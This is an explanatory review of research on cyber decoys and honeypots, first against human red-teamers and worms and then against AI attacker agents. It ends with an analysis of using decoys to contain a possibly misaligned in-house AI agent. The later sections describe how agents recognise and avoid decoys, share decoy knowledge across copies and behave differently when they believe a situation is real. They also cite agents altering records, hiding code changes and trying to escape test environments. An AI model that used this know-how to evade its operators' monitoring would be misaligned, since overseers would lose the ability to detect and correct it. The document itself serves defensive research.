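The follow-up experiment, the Tularosa study, fixed both problems by using many more people and giving each of them one condition on the first day. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports its main results. The analysis included 123 of the 139 professional red-teamers who took part.

Each participant worked alone for a day on a private copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. The researchers added 50 decoys to the network for about half of the participants. The decoys answered scans much as real machines did, but nobody could break into them. Independently of this, about half of the participants received a warning that "there may be deception on the network". This made four groups, including one that received the warning but had no decoys.

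The researchers asked participants to gather as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations, rather than setting a single goal. They recorded participants' keystrokes, network traffic, screens and running notes. They measured progress partly by the use of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines and appeared to work on some decoys.

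| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, false warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful attacks the participant reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys also aimed commands at fewer real machines, 23 on average compared with 32. When they named a target in a command, it was a decoy 52% of the time.

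Every participant who faced decoys set off an alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The first alarm came after 21 minutes on average without a warning and 12 minutes with one. Participants typically took more than two hours to first use the most popular attack tool against a real machine, so a defender would usually have had plenty of time to respond to the first alarm.

But nobody was defending the network, and participants lost nothing by being noticed. Even an ordinary scan set off the alarms, and an attacker with something to lose might have scanned more carefully. The one-day limit was also unusually short, since more than half the participants said their normal jobs last a week or longer. More time would have given them more chances to identify the decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

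The networks with decoys also had twice as many machines. No group faced 100 real machines, so the study can't show how much of the slowdown came from deception and how much from the size of the network. The distinction may not matter to a defender, because adding decoys always makes a network larger, but it matters for predicting how decoys would affect a searcher that can handle large networks easily.

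Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also compared the groups on many measures and mostly left out the comparisons that showed no significant difference. Some of the weaker results may therefore be due to chance, and the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result. The difference in stolen files, for example, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found a similar pattern with deception built into the machines themselves. The deception left participants more confused and surprised, and stopped some of them from completing a data theft. Those who did finish took longer, according to Ferguson-Walter.

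### What the warning did

When decoys were present, warning participants about them made the defence stronger on several measures. Warned participants aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys as unwarned participants did, and set off more alarms in total. They may have been hunting for the deception, as one wrote afterwards of having "wasted a lot of time" looking for it.

Only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned ones. *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) favors the explanation that the warned participants made less progress and so reached the login stage less often. The warned group also misidentified more machines, which fits this explanation better than the possibility that the warning helped them avoid decoys.

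Whether a warning works without any decoys is much less clear. Early questionnaire results in *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, suggested that a warning alone might slow attackers. The later analysis found no statistically significant effect. Participants who received the false warning reported fewer successes and took fewer files than those who received no warning, but they used EternalBlue against real machines just as often. With 28 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

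Participants in the two warned groups took 175 minutes on average to target their first real machine, compared with 129 minutes for the unwarned groups. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, and the comparison combines people who faced decoys with people who didn't.

Some participants blamed decoys that weren't there. One complained that they had spent most of the day "going down rabbit holes". The researchers suspect that a false warning works better on a real network, where old software and careless users produce oddities that an attacker can mistake for traps. The case study's third visit, on a working network, supports this but involved only one team.

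### Traps that hide real weaknesses

Decoys can also draw attention away from a weakness that the defender hasn't fixed. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a questionnaire. It showed 47 people, mostly security professionals, text that an attacker might see while exploring a web application, such as a list of files. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as traps. They gave 3,669 answers to 174 questions.

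Respondents chose to attack a trap in 37% of the answers where there was one, and recognised it in 15%. They also mistakenly reported traps in 9% of the answers about ordinary text. If they also rejected about 9% of real targets, their suspicion would raise the number of decoys a defender needs by only 7%.

The best traps were neither too obvious nor too obscure. Participants recognised a file called "passwords.txt" as a trap in 49% of answers. They seldom marked a fake logging service at all, so it was too inconspicuous to be very useful.

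To measure distraction, Kahlhofer and colleagues showed the same person a text with a real weakness twice, once with an added trap and once without. Over 216 such pairs, participants marked the weakness 87 times (40%) without the trap and 68 times (31%) with it, a fall of 22%. The combined result is unlikely to be due to chance, but only two of the five kinds of trap had a significant effect on their own. Both were fake lines in the information that a web server sends with a page.

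When participants marked several lines including a trap, they marked the trap first only 36% of the time, so the traps don't seem to have worked by being especially attractive. Participants may instead have stopped looking once they had found something to attack. The study was also only a questionnaire, so marking a line had no consequences, and some participants said they had preferred to mark too much than too little.

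A 22% reduction leaves most of the danger in place, but the same traps would be more useful as alarms. If someone has a 37% chance of attacking each trap, independently of the others, ten traps have a 99% chance of catching that person at least once.

### Which effects need a human attacker

The self-doubt in the case study, the hunt for decoys in Tularosa and the distraction in Honeyquest all depended on how people think, so a defender can't assume that decoys will have the same effects on software. A program with a fixed list of attacks has no self-doubt about mistyped commands and doesn't stop reading a page because it has already found something useful. A warning has no effect on it unless someone has designed it to read warnings.

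Fatigue is harder to assess, even for people. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite research linking fatigue and frustration to worse performance among professional operators. Participants in the Tularosa study reported more confusion when they faced decoys, but the groups did not differ significantly in frustration on the first day.

Other effects can be explained without psychology. Half of the machines in the networks with decoys were fake, so an attacker who picked targets at random would have aimed half of all commands at decoys. Participants aimed 52% at them. If each participant had time for a fixed number of attacks, wasting half of them would also have halved the attacks on real machines. The number of EternalBlue attacks actually fell by 25% without a warning and by 78% with one. The larger drop among warned participants may reflect a psychological effect, but the numbers are too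 small to separate it reliably from the effect of wasted attacks.

Wasted commands mattered in the Tularosa study because the attackers had only a day. A program that could attack all 100 machines within an hour would still reach every real one. The 50 decoys would only double its work, though attacking them would still set off the alarms.

In her dissertation, Ferguson-Walter notes that even human attackers can use scripts to avoid most of the mental effort of examining many decoys. She suggests making machines answer inconsistently, so that attackers stop trusting their scripts and check by hand. In the break-even formula, an inspection that costs a cent would then take several minutes of an expert's time. This helps only if the attacker needs a person to resolve the inconsistency.

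### How many honeypots it takes to catch a worm

Programs that search exhaustively are much older than AI attackers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, often by trying internet addresses at random. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

Detecting such a worm takes few honeypots relative to the size of the internet. The usual address system has about 4.3 billion addresses. If 65,536 of them lead to honeypots, one probe in 65,536 reaches a honeypot. A single infected computer that sends 50 probes a second will reach one after about 22 minutes on average, and 150 infected computers together will take about nine seconds. With only one honeypot, the single computer would take almost three years.

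Stopping the worm takes many more. Suppose that whenever an infected computer touches a honeypot, the defender can immediately disinfect that computer and protect it from reinfection. With S vulnerable computers and h honeypots, a random probe is S/h times as likely to hit a vulnerable computer as a honeypot. Early in the outbreak, then,

new infections per infected computer = S/h

The worm's outbreak shrinks once honeypots outnumber the computers left to infect. Faster probing doesn't change this threshold, because the worm then finds victims and honeypots faster by the same factor.

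Niels Provos simulated a similar defence in *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (2004), which introduced Honeyd, a program that lets one computer imitate thousands of honeypots. The simulated worm could infect 360,000 computers. It started from 150 and sent 50 probes a second from each infected computer. When about 262,000 honeypots began working after 20 minutes, they kept the worm from reaching some of the vulnerable computers, but after an hour it had already infected all of them.

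The delay mattered so much because the number of infected computers doubled about every three minutes at first. By the standard formula for such outbreaks, the worm would have infected roughly 22,000 computers after 20 minutes and almost all 360,000 after an hour. No number of honeypots could make up for starting that late. The defence also assumes that the defender is allowed to alter or disconnect other people's computers, which would usually require their owners or internet providers to cooperate.

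### Decoys that programs can learn to avoid

These calculations assume that the worm can't tell which addresses to skip. Some networks of sensors kept their addresses secret but published statistics about the attacks they recorded, so that others could prepare for them. Bethencourt and colleagues showed that an outsider could find these addresses by sending recognisable probes and checking which ones appeared in the public reports. In their simulations, this method located the sensors of a large network, the Internet Storm Center, in less than a week.

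A company faces a similar problem if an intruder can see how it responds to an alarm. If the credential store disappears seconds after the intruder touches a machine, the intruder can infer that the machine was probably a decoy. Waiting would hide the connection but leave the store exposed for longer. Reshuffling the store and all the decoys after every alarm avoids this choice.

Attackers can recognise many honeypots without such careful study, because the default settings were left unchanged. Bridges and colleagues report that scripts for spotting common honeypots are available, so even automated attacks may avoid them. In *Bitter Harvest* (2018), Vetterl and Clayton scanned the internet and recognised 7,605 honeypots. Of those imitating a common remote-login service, 27% had not been updated for more than two and a half years.

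Such surveys can't give a recognition rate, because they count only the honeypots they recognise and nobody knows how many others there are.

Many programs apparently don't check for honeypots at all. In her dissertation, Ferguson-Walter describes a honeypot that recorded more than 500,000 connections in 419 days. Its operators distinguished human attacks from automated ones partly by typing mistakes. The human visitors were mostly unskilled and didn't even delete their command history. A honeypot can therefore attract many attacks without being convincing, so a high count is weak evidence that it would fool a more careful searcher.

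## How AI attackers search among decoys

An AI attacker is a language model connected to tools that let it send requests and run commands. Like a scanning program, it can inspect candidates with little effort, but it also reads what it finds, so a file name or warning can change what it does next. In 2026 several research groups tested how such attackers behave among decoys, some with questionnaires and others with attacks on working systems.

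### Taking the bait after naming it

In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, gave 21 language models the questionnaire that Kahlhofer and colleagues had given to people. The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), summarises the results. The models gave 10,962 answers, which works out at three per question from each model.

| | 47 people | 21 models |
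|---|---|---|
| Attacked the trap | 37% | 78.5% |
| Found the real weakness | 44% | 77.6% |
| Effect of a trap on attacks against a real weakness beside it | 22% fewer | No significant change |

All 21 models attacked traps more often than people did on average, with rates from 61% to 92%. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time and avoided it only 20%. A model's ability to recognise traps had almost no relation to how often it attacked them. Claude Opus 4.8 named traps in 98% of cases and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick named only 10% and attacked 68%.

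This may be a reasonable response to the questionnaire, because the models faced no penalty for marking a trap. A searcher that loses nothing by touching a decoy should attack anything that might be real. Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned this way about an extremely old software version, which it called "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing".

The models' suspicions did not help them choose targets. People attacked real weaknesses about 1.2 times as often as traps, while the models attacked both equally often. By the formula for false rejections, a defender would need no extra decoys against these models. The comparison is rough because the traps and the weaknesses were different pieces of text.

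Traps distracted people but not the models, perhaps because a model marks every promising line it finds. Marking them all also makes alarms more effective against models. If each choice were independent, three traps would have a 99% chance of catching a typical model, while it would take ten to have the same chance of catching a person.

The models took the most obvious bait, such as fake passwords and keys, between 83% and 100% of the time, so the white paper advises defenders to make bait conspicuous. That advice could soon be outdated. The attackers that Cordeiro and colleagues tested recognised nearly all honeypots once they knew what to look for, and if attackers also start avoiding what they recognise, the obvious decoys will fail first.

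### What a warning changes

Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* describes a more realistic test from June 2026. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, had ten models attack a live account on Amazon's cloud service in 951 runs. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of runs, the canaries raised an alarm before the attack succeeded, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

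If every alarm had ended the attack at once, 4.1% of the attacks would have succeeded. About 23 perfect decoys would protect a single target equally well. In practice, someone has to respond within those eight minutes, and half of the runs left less time.

Tracebit also warned some of the agents that they might face deception. According to Cox (2026) in *Context bombs*, the warning made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, calls the experiment a replication of the Tularosa study and reports a particularly large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. In Tularosa, too, people who faced decoys and received a warning made the least progress.

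The result seems to conflict with *Honeyquest for LLMs*, where models attacked traps they had just identified. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues noticed the conflict and called for experiments to test whether the environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy explain it.

Part of the explanation may be that the questionnaire asked every model to mark possible traps. That request was itself a warning, so the results can't show how the models would have behaved without one.

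The two studies also measured different things. The questionnaire counted attacks on traps, while Tracebit counted successful takeovers. A warning can reduce an agent's takeovers without helping it avoid decoys, if it makes the agent leave real targets alone. Even a little excess caution adds up over many steps. If a takeover takes five steps and a warned agent has a 20% chance of wrongly abandoning each one, it completes all five only about a third of the time. In the questionnaire, each model answered in one turn, without tools or memory, so a wrong rejection affected only one answer.

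A later experiment supports this explanation. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a fake security report, planted in the account, that labelled real targets as canaries. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some accepted the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. The fake report served as a warning, although Cox had written that defenders can't use warnings because they don't write the attacker's instructions.

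The trick works only if the attacker trusts the report. An agent that knows about the trick could treat the report as a list of real targets, leaving the company worse off than if it had planted nothing.

The fake report was one of nine traps that Tracebit tested on seven models in 773 runs. Agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps in place, compared with 70 of 71 without them. The account contained ordinary canaries in both cases. More capable models were harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs, although its average run took 81 minutes, up from nine, and cost $21.77, up from $5.55.

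At that price, Astra's attacker pays about $27 for each successful run, which is trivial if the passwords are worth $10,000. The extra 72 minutes matter much more, because the company can use them to respond to an alarm. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only about ten runs for each model and set of traps. Tracebit also excluded runs in which the model refused to attack or its provider blocked it.

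### Decoys beside a working route

Agents that explore a whole network tend to find its decoys. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested agents against a single decoy password planted among about 300 resources, and no agent completed an attack without setting off the decoy's alarm. But Tracebit had told these agents to explore everything and do as much as they could. An agent with a narrower goal can stop as soon as it achieves it.

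In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small language model had to export records from a test system. The system had a real weakness, a debugging page that revealed a working key. It also had decoys, including a fake backup file with a canary key and an outdated service mentioned in the system's documentation. The model read the debugging page, used the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. It did the same when one of the decoys was designed to keep producing new leads. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each kind of decoy, so the results show that an agent can bypass decoys but not how often this happens.

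The next experiment put the decoy where the real key had been. An even smaller model attacked the system in 60 sessions, 20 for each version.

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the weakness prevented every theft, so the canary prevented no additional ones. The canary identified the attacker in 19 sessions, and the system then blocked that attacker for 15 minutes. The model had instructions on where to look for keys and where to export the records, which probably made the canary easier to find.

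A defender should fix known weaknesses before adding decoys, but companies also use decoys because they expect to have missed others. The experiment can't show how much decoys help when a weakness has been missed, because the defended system had no working attack route left.

Where a company places a decoy can also affect its own AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page, used the canary key it found there and lost its access. In another test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the canary key and didn't use it.

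Even a low false alarm rate per task can become a problem if a company uses many agents. If its agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and use a canary in one task out of 1,000, they set off an average of one false alarm a day. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as a short block that affects only one user.

### Lures that leave the real target open

Researchers have also tried to build decoys that keep an AI attacker busy or use its weaknesses against it. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed a set of such defences, called CHeaT, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Some hide assets by exploiting how language models process text, others expose AI attackers with specially designed honeytokens, and others trap them in loops. Another early system, Mantis, by Pasquini and colleagues, hides commands in the replies of decoy services to disrupt the attack or strike back at the attacker.

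These ideas did poorly in a later comparison. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 traps of the CHeaT and Mantis kind around 15 web applications with real, published vulnerabilities. Four models each made three attempts to break into each application. Of the 60 pairings of model and application, 29 led to a break-in without the traps and 29 with them.

Judging by their records, the agents ignored six of the traps because these were unrelated to what they were trying at the time, gave up on another five after one or two checks, and passed over the last two because they already had a working attack.

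AgentSnare tries to avoid these failures by building the decoy while the agent explores it. A notice on the application's pages points to a fake maintenance login. Once the agent enters, a small language model invents files and passwords that fit what the agent seeks, and ordinary software records every invented fact so later replies stay consistent. No agent broke into any of the real applications, even with three attempts. Cowrie, the open-source honeypot, had the same fake entrance but left 19 of the 60 combinations open to attack.

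AgentSnare absorbed about half of the agents' actions. Each agent could take up to 200, so many had plenty left for the real application, and lost time alone may not explain the result. The agents also mistook success on the decoy for completing the task. Of their 724 reports of completion, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy.

Wang and colleagues also tested the system against Rouxii, an attacker that Cordeiro and colleagues built to look for decoys. Rouxii broke into three of the 15 applications when there was no defence, and none when the system was in place. This is limited evidence that the system stops such attackers, because Rouxii rarely succeeded even without the defence.

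Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, had less success with a fake page placed beside a vulnerable one. A language model wrote the fake page's replies and adapted them to the attacker's behaviour. Eight attack programs, each running on two models, made three attempts per model without a defence and three with AgentTrap. They succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence (95.8%) and 38 of 48 with AgentTrap (79.2%). Two programs running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight prevented attacks. Four programs succeeded every time, with or without AgentTrap.

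AgentTrap also tried to make attackers reveal their own API keys, which are passwords that give programs access to paid services. If an attacker kept returning to the fake page, the page asked for a key. In nine runs the attacker looked up the key for its own language model and sent it. Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. Another program, Strix, couldn't reach its own key because it ran its attack tools in an isolated environment. A defender might use a revealed key to get the attacker's account closed, so the attacker would lose more by touching a decoy.

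A few words in the right decoy can stop some models. Tracebit filled its decoy password with text about dangerous biology or topics politically sensitive in China. Such text can trigger the safety rules of the model or its provider, and the agent then refuses to continue. In 152 runs with five models, this reduced the share of runs that reached administrator access from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 93% to zero.

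The agents in the AgentSnare comparison could ignore a trap, but an agent can't ignore a refusal by its own model or provider. The method therefore depends on safety rules that an attacker may be able to avoid. Tracebit had not tested models with their safety training removed. The text can also stop a company's own AI agents if they read it, so Tracebit suggests choosing topics that trigger refusals only in models the company doesn't use.

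### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real weakness reachable, so they work only while the attacker prefers the decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) instead used decoys to decide which visitors should lose access to the real application.

Before an attack, two AI agents study the application's source code, predict up to ten places where an attacker might strike, and plan fake pages and passwords. A program called a router then monitors every visitor. If a visitor touches a decoy or sends an attack to one of the predicted places, the router marks the visitor as an attacker and sends that request and all later ones to an isolated copy of the application, which contains a fake secret. The planning cost about $2 per application, and the router uses no language model during an attack.

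Roh and colleagues tested this on two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an attack program that appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without the defence | Compromised with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 that the researchers used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 |
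| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Each attacker had one counted run per application and condition. Only 31 of ARTEX's defended runs on the first 40 applications were valid, mostly because it used a forbidden web tool in seven others. It did not compromise the real application in those runs either. ARTEX had no successes against the defence on the 30 applications that it could break into without the defence and attacked validly with it, but a true success rate of up to about 12% would still be consistent with that result.

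With the defence in place, ARTEX still broke into the copies of 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, but the real versions stayed safe. In tests of this defence and an extended version of it, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

Decoys accounted for less than half of the confirmations. In the 51 valid runs with ARTEX, the router identified the attacker 23 times from a decoy and 28 times from an attack on a predicted place. Roh and colleagues did not test a system that blocked the same requests, so blocking might have protected the applications equally well. The copy still has an advantage over blocking, because a convincing copy may hide the detection from the attacker, while a lost connection reveals it at once.

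### Before the router identifies the attacker

The real application remains exposed until the router confirms an attacker. The router usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, in less than half a minute. In two runs, ARTEX had already sent several attacks to the real application by then, but none worked. In another run, before opening a decoy, it sent more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded against five applications, and on one of them it received the real secret before the router had confirmed it as an attacker.

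On the first 40 applications, the plans' predictions included the vulnerable part of the program in only 22 of 39 cases. ARTEX still compromised nothing, because it tried many other things first, which exposed it. The model in Ghifiardi's first experiment went straight to the weakness, and an attacker that did the same here could finish before the router had any evidence of an attack.

The greatest untested risk is an attacker that changes its identity. The router in these experiments received all of the attacker's traffic through one channel, so it never had to link separate requests to the same attacker. On the internet, it would have to link them using something like a network address or a login session. Roh and colleagues note that an attacker with a new identity would start again as an unknown visitor.

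Such an attacker could develop a working attack on the copy, which has the same weakness as the real application, then change the attack's address and send only the finished version to the original. For the easier of the 20 new applications, a finished attack typically took two or three requests, fewer than ARTEX usually made before the router confirmed it. The router would still catch a rehearsed attack at once if it hit one of the predicted places, but the attack might succeed if the plan had missed the weakness.

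A defender could make this harder by removing the weakness from the copy once an attack has worked there, or by using that attack to find and fix the weakness in the real application. The second option also protects against other attackers.

Roh and colleagues tested for false alarms with a harmless program that followed links, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs. But the program didn't log in, search or upload anything, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users. The router never moves anyone back, so a customer wrongly confirmed as an attacker would keep using a fake application until somebody noticed.

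### Which ways of adapting researchers have observed

Attacking real and fake targets alike is the best documented habit of AI attackers. It appeared in all 21 models that answered the questionnaire, and agents in the AgentSnare experiment switched back and forth between the decoy and the real application. Going straight to the goal is much less well documented. Ghifiardi saw it in two sessions with one small model, on a system where the working route was easy to find.

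Agents can also limit the effort they put into a decoy. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, agents did this using stopping rules and checks that the researchers had designed. Agents also gave up on five of AgentSnare's fixed traps after one or two checks, which suggests that attackers sometimes limit their effort without special rules.

Nobody has shown that AI attackers find targets more easily by sharing what they know about decoys, although the means to share it exist. All ARTEX runs in the Gingerbread House experiments shared a database, which returned records from other tasks in 147 of 176 runs. In 22 runs, these included records of an earlier attack on the same weakness. Roh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the records helped ARTEX or misled it, but the defence still had a significant effect when they left out the tasks with these overlapping records. A proper test would let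 many copies of an AI attacker attack the same network, with and without a shared list of decoys.

Waiting is also only a prediction. An attacker could leave after an alarm and return weeks later, or send so few requests that nobody connects them, but the experiments were too short to show this. Ghifiardi's 60 sessions lasted at most 90 seconds each, ARTEX had about 25 minutes per defended application, and Tracebit's longest runs had a limit of two hours. With so little time, an agent had no reason to wait. A real attacker may have months, and a language model costs nothing while it isn't running.

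## Using decoys to contain a possibly misaligned AI agent

The AI attackers in these experiments came from outside, but an organisation may also worry about an agent it runs itself. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent works inside the network every day and needs many files and passwords there, but it has no legitimate reason to use the credential store. The company suspects that the agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operators don't share, and that it may look for access it shouldn't have.

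The company needs decoys that raise an alarm when the agent touches them, such as canary keys and fake copies of the store. Decoys meant to use up the agent's time would only waste the company's money, because it pays for the agent's computing.

### How an insider differs from an intruder

The company builds the agent's environment and can pick the store's location at random after training ends, so the agent can't have learned it beforehand. The company also gives each copy of the agent an identity and can route all the copies' traffic through one point. The router in the Gingerbread House experiment lacked such safeguards against visitors who returned under a new identity.

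Alarms can also work quickly. In a test on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi measured about 0.3 seconds between the start of an attacker's login to a decoy and the first refusal of the attacker's requests elsewhere. A legitimate program on the same system completed all 100 of its requests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an alarm that needs no decoy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

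The penalty for being caught may be heavy too, because shutdown would end the agent's chance of pursuing any of its aims. If the agent would lose more from shutdown than it would gain from the access, V/L is below 1, and a single decoy is enough to make the search unprofitable.

But nobody knows how to measure V or L for an AI agent. An agent may lose little by being shut down if it expects a newer model to replace it soon, or if other copies will keep pursuing the same aims. An agent that is simply determined to finish its task may not consider the risk at all. So it is safer to base the number of decoys on the agent's chance of success, which doesn't depend on V or L.

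Another difference favours the agent. The company may run hundreds of copies of the same model, so if one copy can recognise a flaw in a decoy, the others probably can too, even if they never communicate.

If a developer trains a new model on records of earlier agents' work that include encounters with decoys, the model may learn what decoys look like without touching any. Training that rewards agents for leaving decoys alone may also teach them to recognize decoys, because an agent can earn the reward either by respecting the limits of its task or by getting better at spotting decoys. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping these records out of the training data and using new decoy designs for each model.

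The company also doesn't know what goals a misaligned agent would pursue. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. An agent can do all of this with material it already has, without searching for anything, so it may never encounter a decoy.

The same is true of an agent that already knows a way to the store, like Ghifiardi's first model, so the company should first remove any access the agent doesn't need.

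### One store and a 5% limit

Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance that an agent searching for the store reaches it without setting off an alarm. With k perfect decoys, the chance is 1/(k + 1), so the company needs 19. Searching would then also have negative expected value for any agent that values the access at less than 19 times what it would lose by being caught.

Now suppose the agent recognises each decoy with probability r = 0.5 and leaves it alone, and each alarm works with probability a = 0.9. A decoy stops the agent only if the agent fails to recognise it and the alarm works, which happens with probability

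b = (1 − r) × a = 0.45

A recognised decoy has the same effect on the search as one with a broken alarm, so the formula for unreliable alarms covers both problems. With more than a few decoys, it gives

chance of reaching the store ≈ 1/((k + 1)b)

For this to be at most 5%, k has to be at least 44.

Suppose ten copies of the agent search together and share what they find. If the first alarm makes the company protect the store against all of them, 44 decoys are still enough. If each alarm stops only the copy that caused it, the agent's chance of success is about ten times as high, and the company needs 444 decoys.

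| Assumptions | Decoys needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| Perfect decoys and alarms, one copy | 19 |
| The agent recognises half of the decoys | 39 |
| One alarm in ten also fails | 44 |
| Ten copies, and the first alarm protects the store from all of them | 44 |
| Ten copies, and each alarm stops only one | 444 |

If the company has only 44 decoys and stops one copy at a time, the ten copies reach the store about half the time. Ghifiardi's system also stopped only the agents that used a decoy. In one test, three of five attacking agents used a canary and lost their access, while the other two kept theirs. Stopping agents individually spares innocent ones, which matters if false alarms are common. The company can get most of this benefit and still protect the store in most cases by suspending only the agent that touched the decoy and immediately changing the real store's passwords.

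The table assumes the failures are independent. If there is a 10% chance that the whole alarm system is down, or that the model has learned the pattern behind all the decoys, no number of decoys can meet the 5% limit.

The 5% chance of success also applies only to a single search. If the company mistakes each touch of a decoy for an accident and puts the agent back to work, an agent that searches up to three times has a 14% chance of success, even if the company reshuffles everything between searches.

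### When the agent touches nothing

After some months the company may find that the agent has touched no decoys. Suppose the agent would touch a decoy on a share p of the occasions when it could. The chance that it passes n independent decoys without touching any is

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long silence is very unlikely. The company can be 95% confident that p is no higher than the value at which silence would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

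p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 untouched decoys, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. After 20, the limit is about 15%. Ghifiardi, using a slightly different method, gives 16.1% as the upper limit on the success rate of an attack that failed 20 times out of 20.

If an agent performs 1,000 tasks a day and each gives it one opportunity to misbehave, a limit of 1% still allows it to misbehave ten times a day. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 untouched decoys.

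Recognition weakens the inference. If the agent recognises a share r of the decoys and avoids them, its silence covers only the rest, and the limit becomes

3/(n(1 − r))

With 300 decoys, the limit is 2% if the agent recognises half of them and 33% if it recognises 97%. If the alarms work only nine times in ten, both limits rise by a ninth.

Each decoy also has to be a separate chance to misbehave. If the agent meets the 300 decoys during ten tasks, 30 in each, and decides once per task whether to look around, the company has made only ten observations. The limit is then about 26% instead of 1%.

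If an agent misbehaves only when it is sure the target is real, the fact that it has not touched any decoys puts no limit on how often it misbehaves with real targets. It would ignore any number of decoys and might still take every real opportunity. In the formula, r is 1 for such an agent, so the denominator is zero.

Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes a situation is real. In simulations of an office, Anthropic found that a Claude model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. That doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since a model may describe a situation in whatever way suits what it is about to do. Still, a company can't assume that an agent that leaves targets alone when it doubts they are real will also do so when it is sure they are.

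The company can partly avoid the problem by monitoring the real password store as closely as the decoys. If no alarm goes off there, this suggests the agent hasn't accessed a real target, however good it is at spotting fakes. But the first alarm may come when the agent already has the passwords.

### When the agent touches a decoy

Touching a decoy is also weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. Suppose 1% of agents are misaligned, and 95% of misaligned agents and 2% of benign agents touch a decoy. Out of 10,000 agents, 95 of the 100 misaligned ones and 198 of the 9,900 benign ones would touch a decoy. Only 95 of those 293 agents, or about 32%, would be misaligned.

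Benign agents cause most of the touches because there are many more of them. The table shows what happens when one of the three figures changes.

| Change | Share of touches that mean misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| All misaligned agents take the bait | 34% |
| Only 0.2% of benign agents take it | 83% |
| Only 0.1% of agents are misaligned | 4.5% |

Making the bait more tempting hardly helps, and it makes things worse if it also tempts benign agents. The company gains much more by keeping decoys away from ordinary work, though this gets harder as it adds decoys. If 44 decoys in the network are together to catch no more than 2% of benign agents, each decoy can catch only about one in 2,200.

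A second decoy can reduce the doubt about whether an agent is misaligned. If an agent touches both decoys, and the two touches are independent, the chance that it is misaligned rises from 32% after the first touch to 96% after the second. But benign agents often touch a decoy for a reason, such as an ambiguous instruction, that may also lead them to the next one. If 40% of the benign agents that touched the first decoy also touch the second, the chance rises only to 53%.

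The company can often learn more by comparing many copies of the same model. If 1,000 copies each pass one decoy, a benign model produces about 20 touches and a model that takes the bait 95% of the time produces about 950, so the company can easily tell them apart. A model that misbehaves in only one run out of 100 would produce about 30 touches instead of 20, a difference almost small enough to be chance.

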